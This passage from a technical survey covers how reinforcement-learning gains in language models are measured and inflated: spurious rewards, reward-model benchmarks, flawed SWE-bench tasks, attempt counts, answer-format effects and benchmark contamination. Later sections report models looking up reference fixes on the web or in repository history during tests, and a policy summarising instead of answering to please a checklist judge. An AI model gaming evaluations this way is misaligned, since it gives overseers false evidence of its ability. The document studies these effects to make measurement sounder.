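The best-supported explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen useful behaviors a model already has, even when the rewards contain no information about correctness. A poor starting prompt makes the gain look larger. There is also strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but researchers still disagree about how much of the gain came from memorization rather than skill. Gupta and Joshi consider this question open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. Researchers also disagree about the role of clipping. None of this evidence supports the idea that wrong labels work as well as correct ones.

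A gain over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a dataset's labels are useful. In the original experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than assigning rewards by coin flip and 15.3 more than the format reward. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards as diagnostic controls and testing several model families. This advice and the other studies suggest the following comparisons.

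| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The untrained model with several prompts | A starting score that is too low |
| Reward for the answer format alone | Gains from learning how to present an answer |
| Coin-flip rewards | Gains from strengthening existing habits |
| A model from another family | Effects specific to one model's pretraining |
| Test questions newer than the model, or newly generated | Memorised questions and answers |
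| The same training questions with corrected labels | An underestimate of what label errors cost |

Each training control needs several runs, reported with their average and spread. A single run with coin-flip rewards could miss the effect or greatly exaggerate it, as the OLMo experiments show. Format rewards and coin flips need no labels, so they require only compute. Correcting labels takes more work, but a developer can start with a sample, as Zhu and Kang did with 600 database questions.

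## Benchmarks used to judge the trained model

Developers judge whether a dataset was worth its price by training a policy on it and comparing benchmark scores before and after. Flaws in the benchmark, such as faulty tests, too few questions or a program that parses answers incorrectly, can account for part of any gain. Training a policy is expensive, so developers who use a reward model usually test it first on responses whose ranking they already know.

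### Tests for reward models

The original RewardBench (2024) gives the reward model a prompt with two responses and measures how often it scores the better one higher. Random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct response and three wrong ones for most prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on the new version, and much of that drop could come from the format alone. If a reward model ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it ranks the correct response above all three wrong ones on only 73% of prompts.

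RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people asked chatbots, so they do not overlap with the benchmarks developers later use to evaluate the policy. In the ties domain, a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. A good reward model scores all of them above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. The final score weights the six domains equally, so each of the 102 ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts. The top model in the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1 but scored 66.3 on precise instructions.

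Other benchmarks of this kind include *RM-Bench* (2024), which includes polished wrong answers, and PPE, a larger collection of 18,593 prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE and compared its scores with the results of actual training.

### Whether a higher score predicts a better policy

A higher RewardBench 2 score predicts better results when the reward model only has to choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks, which is nearly the same task as RewardBench 2 itself. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average accuracy of its picks was 0.87.

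In reinforcement learning, a higher RewardBench 2 score did not reliably lead to a better trained model. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, separately with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that suited the starting model raised its average to about 60, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different model lineage or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

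Other studies found an even weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, whose errors may have weakened the correlation.

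Their explanation is that accuracy counts every misranking equally, while the harm depends on what the policy currently writes. Suppose the policy's responses score 0.6 on average, and the reward model gives a good response 0.2 and a bad one 0.3. The order is wrong, but training makes both responses less likely, so the mistake usually does little damage unless the good response was among the best available. Some mistakes help. If the policy often writes a mediocre response and rarely an excellent one, rewarding the mediocre one can keep the policy writing it for a long time, while an undeserved low score would make it less likely. Shang and colleagues tried ignoring misrankings in which the worse response scores below the policy's average. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

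A reward model can be accurate on a fixed set of responses but fail to separate the policy's own rollouts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that had strong accuracy on stored responses but gave all four rollouts almost the same reward in each of the eight groups examined. GRPO then magnifies tiny differences that may be noise. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose rewards varied more trained the strongest policy. The tasks can also limit how much a better reward helps. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of training groups had all eight answers right or all eight wrong, so a more accurate reward could add almost nothing in those groups.

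*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but training with the immediate judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one experiment, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy trained with the original judge.

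The ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter model that answers immediately and was trained by the same method as the immediate judges. It may share their preferences, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

### A low-scoring judge that trained better policies

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that grades each response against yes-or-no requirements written for the prompt, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?" A 72-billion-parameter model rates the response on each requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and a program also checks the requirements that code can test. On RewardBench, this judge scored 80.7 for difficult chat, 71.4 for safety and 88.5 for reasoning. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored higher on all three, with 89.9, 93.0 and 98.1.

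The team used each judge to choose preference pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. ArmoRM, another reward model, mostly scores higher than the checklist judge on RewardBench.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict scoring by prompt | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
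| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

The checklist judge produced the best policy on the first three benchmarks, which count how many instructions a response follows. A checklist measures much the same thing, so this result is less surprising than the RewardBench scores suggest. Skywork did better on the two chat benchmarks. A developer should therefore choose a judge based on what the policy has to do, and test it in a short training run before trusting its rank.

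The experiment used fixed pairs, so the policy had little chance to find weaknesses in the judge. Even so, some policies in early trials wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, and the team had to add a general requirement against this.

### Tests for the trained policy

Benchmarks for the trained model mostly use the same kinds of grader as the training data: answer keys for mathematics, test suites for code and agent tasks, and AI judges for open-ended chat. For instruction following, IFEval uses programs to check requirements such as a minimum number of words.

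A benchmark is saturated when strong models pass nearly all of its tests. The few remaining failures may then reflect faulty tests more than ability. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of code written by language models, describes how saturated coding benchmarks had become.

| Benchmark | What the policy does | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, MBPP | Writes short functions | Saturated |
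| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs bugs in Python projects | Top score of 97.00%; OpenAI stopped reporting it in February |
| SWE-bench Pro | Makes longer changes to software projects | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July |
| DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode | Completes repository and agent tasks | Widely used in model releases |
| GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME | Answers mathematics questions | Still used in research |
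| IFBench | Follows unfamiliar instructions | Still used in research |
| AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Answers open-ended requests | Still used in research |

Saturating HumanEval also does not mean that a model has solved coding, because the pass rate does not measure security or code quality. On SusVibes, which tests security as well as function, leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks. SlopCodeBench makes agents extend their own programs repeatedly, and the code usually becomes more verbose and worse structured.

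### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, which took its tasks from bug reports and fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. In 2024, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), this removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and 500 of the rest became the new benchmark. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 16% on the original.

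By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any flaws they found. The audit found material flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of these tasks.

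In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for one task in the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality not requested in the description. One task describes a single fault in the algebra program SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

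The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. These were tasks that models often fail, so they are more likely to have tests that reject correct solutions. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which would make the overall rate 16.4% if the other 362 of the benchmark's 500 tasks had no flaws. Some of those probably have flaws too, especially overly lenient tests, which do not make models fail. Rajan's search found such tests in many of the tasks it sampled from the same benchmark.

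OpenAI also found that every model it tested, from three developers, could reproduce the reference fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. This knowledge helps particularly on flawed tasks, because the reference fix contains the names that the tests require. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

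### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation made about five months earlier.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their review 249 were broken, or 34.1%. These percentages, unlike the 59.4%, refer to the whole public set. They may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

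An independent audit of the whole set found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because it also counts a task as broken if its tests accept an incomplete fix. The agent review found that such tasks made up 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 9.4%. Excluding them lowers OpenAI's figures for broken tasks to 23.3% and 24.7%, near the top of the independent range. The remaining broken tasks include ones with misleading descriptions, some of which a lucky or persistent model might solve.

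### How broken tasks limit a score

Suppose a share b of tasks reject correct solutions because of requirements the policy cannot know. If the policy solves a share s of the sound tasks and passes a share m of the broken ones anyway, its score is

$$S=(1-b)\,s+b\,m$$

A policy that relies only on the description and the code passes almost none of the broken tasks (m ≈ 0), so its score cannot exceed about 1 − b, where b is the share of tasks that are broken. If 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are broken in this way, the limit is about 83.6%. The top score of 97.00% corresponds to 485 tasks, so that system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 broken ones.

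Memorised fixes are only one possible explanation. A strong model can guess some missing details from a project's conventions, and OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate of 80.3% is also above the 75% to 77% limit that OpenAI's figures imply when the lenient tests are left out.

Flawed tasks can also create an apparent gain from training. Suppose two policies both solve 80% of the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the first passes none of the flawed tasks, it scores 66.9%. If the second has seen the fixes and passes 60% of the flawed tasks, it scores 76.7%. The second policy scores almost 10 points higher without being any better at repairing code.

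### Unequal numbers of attempts

A model gets a higher score if it has more attempts at each question and only one has to be right. Researchers call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a policy solves a question with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and one correct answer is enough, its expected score is 30% with one attempt and 94% with eight. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that researchers often give the trained model many attempts and the starting model only one or five. The comparison could then show a large gain even if training had changed nothing.

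Another measure, avg@k, averages the scores of k attempts at each question. More attempts make this average steadier but do not raise its expected value. The two measures are easy to confuse in a results table because both use multiple attempts.

Tu and colleagues reran several published models with the same budget and settings. Their results on AIME 2024 differed from the published ones by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and by 6.14 for Polaris-7B. They attribute such gaps to the number of attempts and to differences in prompts and dataset versions. Several widely cited gains became much smaller or disappeared in matched comparisons.

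Kadam found a similar effect with 66 techniques for improving the quality of generated code, including some that train the model. Of these, 51 seemed to help when compared with a single ordinary attempt. When Kadam then compared the techniques with generating several programs and picking the best, only one was clearly better at its main goal. With 66 comparisons, chance alone could produce one such result.

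A policy can also gain points by declining fewer questions. If a benchmark gives no points for wrong or missing answers, guessing can raise a score but not lower it. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, these two models' accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced unanswered questions almost as much, so the effect is not specific to reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting unanswered questions alongside accuracy.

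### Error on a 30-question test

A year's AIME consists of two papers with 15 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score from one attempt per question is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 50% on a benchmark with 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 32% to 68%. With 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

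Averaging repeated attempts removes only part of this error. Suppose a policy always solves 10 of the questions, never solves another 10, and solves the last 10 half the time. The table gives the standard error in points for rerunning the policy on the same test and for running it on a new test of similar questions.

| Attempts averaged | Same 30 questions | 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
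| 32 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

*DAPO* reports averages of 32 attempts, which makes the score on this test precise but still a rough guide to how the policy would do on next year's. The 8-point gain from its filter is equivalent to 2.4 questions. Rerunning the same two policies on the same questions would probably reproduce most of that gain, but a different contest or a second training run might not.

Comparing two policies question by question helps, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. But 30 questions still give limited evidence. Suppose each model attempts every question once, and the trained policy solves five that the starting model missed but misses two that the starting model solved. The score rises by 10 points, but if training had made no difference, at least five of those seven changes would still be improvements 23% of the time.

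### Gains from answer format

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often trains the policy to put its final answer in a box, which is where many answer-extraction programs search first. The benchmark score can therefore rise because the program extracts more answers, even if the answers are no better.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in October 2026 on multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with reinforcement learning both gave the correct option, B, for a question about a runner's speed. The starting model wrote it in a sentence and the trained one put it in a box, so a program that read only boxes marked the first answer wrong. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, that program reported a gain of 30.6 points. Another program, which accepted a clearly stated answer in either form, found a gain of 9.8 points in the same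 responses. The format share of the gain is

$$\frac{30.6-9.8}{30.6}=68\%$$

Lyu repeated this comparison with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, using answer-extraction programs from public code. The average gain was 22.5 points with those programs and 4.0 with Lyu's own. Across all the comparisons with a clear gain, format accounted for 82% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77.4% to 87.2%. The share was 77% when language models replaced Lyu's program on a sample of the responses. Prompting the models to put their answers in a box lowered the share only from 82% to 79%, because the trained models still used the box more often.

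These figures do not mean that 82% of published gains are false, because Lyu generated the responses with new prompts and applied some extraction programs to benchmarks their developers had not used them for. The result also depends on the model. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, since the starting model already used a box when asked. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both models in a pair boxed nearly all their answers, so scoring with programs that extract only boxed answers showed almost no gain from format.

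The measured gain depends heavily on the program used to extract answers from the model's responses. For the same models, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains from different programs differed by a median of 15 points. A developer who has kept the responses can check for this effect by scoring them again with a second extraction program, which requires no further training.

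## How benchmark contamination arises and is detected

A model can also score higher because it has already seen the test questions or their answers. If a fraction l of the questions leaked, and the model solves a fraction m of those and a fraction s of the rest, the leak adds l(m − s) to its score, by the same formula as for broken tasks.

Leaks inflate the scores of weak models the most. Suppose a model would solve 50% of the items without any leak, but 20% of them leaked and it solves 95% of those. Its score is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%, a gain of 9 points. If the model could already solve 90% of the items, the same leak would add only 1 point.

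Leaked benchmark items can make training appear to improve a model more than it did, even if the starting model had seen the same items. For example, if 20% of the items leaked, a starting model that solves 60% of those and 50% of the rest scores 52%. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy on the leaked items to 95%, the score rises to 59%, although the model is no better at the other questions.

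### How test items leak

Benchmark questions and answers appear on web pages and in code repositories that developers collect for pretraining. Bug-repair benchmarks are especially vulnerable because a recent copy of a project usually contains the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six such benchmarks and found over 85% of their source repositories in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. More than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' later code.

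Reinforcement learning data can overlap with benchmarks because both need questions with checkable answers, and their builders take them from the same contests, examinations and GitHub repositories. Builders also copy from existing datasets, so one leaked benchmark question can end up in several. A leaked question in an RLVR dataset usually comes with a final answer but no worked solution. A policy that never finds the answer learns nothing from the question, but if it solves the question 10% of the time, repeated rewards can raise that rate close to 100%.

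Rewritten copies of test items are harder to remove from training data than exact copies. Suppose a test question reads "A shop sells pens for 3 dollars and notebooks for 5 dollars. How much do 4 pens and 2 notebooks cost?" A model asked to produce new training questions might write "Notebooks cost $5 each and pens cost $3 each. Find the total price of two notebooks and four pens." The two versions share no run of nine words, so a filter like the one in *Klear-Reasoner* would keep the copy. Training on it would still reward the policy for answering 22, which is also the answer to the test question. A copy with different numbers would not reveal that answer, but it would let the policy practise the method that the test question requires.

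A model can also retrieve a solution during the test, from the web or from files in the test environment, even if nothing from the benchmark was in its training data. The software that runs the test can leak answers too, for example by including them in the prompt.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked nine agent benchmarks for exposure during training, retrieval during the test and leaks through the test software. They could not rule out any of the three for any benchmark, but they counted missing records as unknown rather than safe. They confirmed leaks in only four benchmarks, all through the test software. They also ran 40 web searches based on 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Seven searches led directly to solution information and 23 led to part of it. This shows that a model could find the answers, but not that any model did.

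### Text overlap and free continuation

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for benchmark items. A match proves that the item was in the data, though not that it changed the score. Few developers publish their data, so outsiders usually have to look for evidence of contamination in the model's behaviour.

One approach is to test whether the model can complete a truncated question, as in the MATH-500 experiments, but the visible part may help it guess the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) avoids this problem by giving base models, which have had no fine-tuning, a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they answer. It counts an item as leaked only if the item was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, including any options and the reference answer.

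The table shows the percentage of items that leaked from three of the 20 benchmarks, and the average score on all 20 before and after marking every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
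| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After answering one OpenBookQA question, the ERNIE model wrote 15 more questions in the order of the test set, and 14 of them matched the test set exactly. On HumanEval, it reproduced the typo "examble" from one of the problems. These matches are hard to explain unless the model was trained on the test data.

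The adjustment moves the ERNIE model from first place to last, but it underestimates ability. In the earlier example, it would lower a score of 59% to 40%, although the true figure is 50%. The ERNIE model's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66% because only six of the 164 problems had no detected leak, even though the model solved all six.

On GSM8K, the adjusted score is 74 points lower than the original. Based on these figures, the model appears to have solved about 92% of the leaked questions and 86% of the others, so leakage would have inflated its score by only about 5 points. The inflation could be larger if some of the other questions were also leaked and the test missed them.

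The strict matching rule misses leaks because it rejects paraphrases, equivalent answers and programs with renamed variables. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests, but the ERNIE model leaked only 6.1% of it, probably because the reference programs differ.

Matches can also occur without contamination. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. These matches account for up to 0.6 of the 1.5 points that the DeepSeek model loses, if the averages include them.

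### Contamination during reinforcement learning

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning make the exact text in the training data more probable under the model. Many detection methods therefore flag items with unusually high probability, although simple or common text can also score high. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses itself, so the dataset may contain no solution text for these methods to detect.

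In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately added half of the questions from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to a reinforcement learning dataset to test whether detection methods could identify them. They ran similar experiments with two kinds of logic puzzle. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen leaked item a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A standard likelihood test, adapted to score the model's responses, averaged 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.53 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

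Their own method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a question, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It records the model's uncertainty at each token, measured as entropy, and compares the two sequences E₁ and E₂:

$$\text{score}=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(n_1,n_2)}{\max(n_1,n_2)}$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two responses, and the method pads the shorter sequence with zeros. A high score suggests that the model is repeating a line of reasoning that earned rewards in training. The method needs only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which some commercial models provide.

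Self-Critique averaged an AUC of 0.70 on the Qwen model and 0.64 on the DeepSeek model. These scores are better than those of the likelihood tests but too low to judge individual questions reliably. The AIME results are also imprecise, since with 15 leaked and 15 clean questions, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09.

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in the model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights. Their method hides key information in a question and measures how much the activations change, compared with the changes for similar questions. It also measures how much the activations vary when the question is reworded. The researchers expected the activations for a memorised question to change a lot when information is missing but little when the question is reworded.

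On LIMR, one of three open models tested, the method reached an AUC of 0.80. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean questions, it caught 46% of the leaked ones. At these rates, about 70% of flags would be correct if 20% of a benchmark had leaked, but only about 16% if 2% had. The test may also have been too easy. All the leaked questions came from the models' training sets and all the clean ones from AIME 2026, so the method could partly be detecting differences between the two sources.

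*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for another sign of contamination in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks with hidden tests. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent requirements from the hidden tests on nine of them, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. For example, one task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions for this task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task does not mention them.

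An AI judge did the counting, and some of these could be good guesses, since vocal ranges follow musical conventions. But reinforcement learning could teach such rules even if the tests' text never entered the training data, because the rewards depend on what the tests accept.

### Repeated sessions and matched controls

A model that remembers a solution may write it the same way every time. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified problems in five separate sessions each. On two problems, all five patches were identical and nearly matched the reference fix, and the model wrote them in under six seconds without explaining its reasoning. On a third, the patches were nearly identical to one another but did not resemble the reference. The method found no sign of recall on one of the three problems that earlier reports had suggested were contaminated.

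A model could work out a simple one-line fix the same way five times, so identical patches do not prove recall. Song chose control problems that fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards had solved, and the patches for these problems may have varied more because the problems were harder. Nine problems are too few to tell whether recall or difficulty explains the difference.

Matched controls address differences in difficulty by comparing benchmark items with similar items from outside the benchmark. In an earlier study that Song cites, models had to name the file that needed fixing from the bug report alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other projects. The gap could reflect memorisation, but it could also arise because SWE-bench Verified has clearer reports or simpler projects.

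Yang and colleagues therefore paired each benchmark task with a control, a bug fix from the same repository that was similar in size and made within a year of it. They dropped 99 of the initial 199 pairs, mainly because many reports named the correct file. Given three guesses, GPT-4.1 found a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, with a 95% interval for the difference of −3 to +23 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 64% and 57%, with an interval of −7 to +21.

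These results neither confirm nor rule out an effect of benchmark exposure. The controls were also public, so both models may have seen them in pretraining. The comparison can detect extra familiarity with the benchmark, but not memorisation that affects the benchmark and the controls equally. Yang and colleagues also tried to measure whether the models reproduced lines from the reference fixes, but their scoring program failed its own validation.

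### Excluding fixes the model probably saw

BenchChecker, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, estimates which fixes were in a model's training data by combining the model's output with the public history of each project. It first gives the model the beginnings of code snippets that are repeated in the project but rare elsewhere, and counts how many it completes exactly. If a model that had never seen the project would complete each snippet with probability P₀, the chance of at least k completions out of n is

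$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With P₀ = 0.1, six or more completions out of 20 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If the model passes this test, the tool checks whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff. It first compares the text and, if that is inconclusive, runs the benchmark's tests on the later code. In trials with three open models whose training data were known, the AUC was around 0.9.

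Excluding the suspect items from medium-difficulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench lowered the success rates of most of the top ten submissions by more than 20% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to below 40%). The effect shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 systems. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation, which fits the inflation formula because a model that can already solve most items gains little from a leak.

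The drop in score on the clean set measures memorisation only indirectly. A model may have seen a fix without remembering it, and the excluded items may have been easier than the rest. For example, fixes that later developers rewrote stay in the clean set and may come from more complicated parts of a project. Comparing tasks of similar difficulty only partly solves this problem.

### Solutions retrieved during the test

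*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes how Cursor, a coding tools company, analyzed model performance on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing which ones had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the repository's saved history for it. Of the model's successful solutions, 63% used a retrieved fix.

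Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloads from approved software registries. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, although it may have memorised some of the fixes in training.

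Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table gives each model's pass rate, using the highest effort setting listed for models with several.

| Model | Open environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

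Composer 2.5 scores higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open environment but lower than both in the restricted one, so retrieval can change rankings as well as raise scores. The size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and telling the model to work without stopping led to more attempts to retrieve the fix. Blocking the internet may also lower scores by cutting off legitimate documentation.

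According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the data company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the fix from the repository's history in more than 12% of reviewed SWE-bench Pro attempts. Vaughan (2026) reports in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 points lower under controls against such shortcuts. Older models seem to have retrieved fixes less often. When the US standards agency NIST reviewed one attempt per model at each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it found only two solutions based on newer versions of the code, both by OpenAI's o3.

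Retrieval is also a problem during training. If a training environment contains the fix, the policy earns the same reward for finding it as for writing it, so it can learn to search for answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes how the company removed the saved history from its SWE-bench Pro environments and then found further shortcuts, some of which could not be removed by changing the benchmark alone.

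### Refreshed, private and newly written benchmarks

The simplest defence against contamination is to test a model on questions published after its training cutoff. Kadam found that techniques for improving code quality lowered the correctness of strong models on HumanEval+ by up to 9.94 points. On problems from programming contests held after all the models' training cutoffs, none of the techniques had a clear effect on correctness. One possible explanation is that the techniques disrupted memorised HumanEval+ solutions. If so, contamination can make a method look harmful as well as helpful.

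The test questions must be newer than both the pretraining text and the reinforcement learning data, which a developer may have collected much later. This can be hard to confirm because some developers do not publish a cutoff date for any stage of training. A new contest can also reuse an old idea. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the training data for similar questions where possible, and including at least one test set whose questions the model cannot complete when they are truncated.

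Refreshing a benchmark with new questions makes results harder to compare over time. If one model scores 60% on this year's contest and an older one scored 55% on last year's, the difference may come from the questions rather than the models. Running both models on the new questions solves this, but only if the older model is still available.

Benchmark developers can avoid leaks by writing new tasks instead of waiting for the next contest. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark has 113 original tasks in 91 open-source repositories. Nobody has submitted the solutions to those repositories, and the models have no internet access during the test. At $200 to $2,000 per task, the usual price range for training tasks, writing 113 would cost about $23,000 to $226,000. With so few tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points.

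Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on its tasks or on imitations of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models' scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with their scores on modified versions of those tasks from another benchmark, MaxxBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could reflect training aimed at the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

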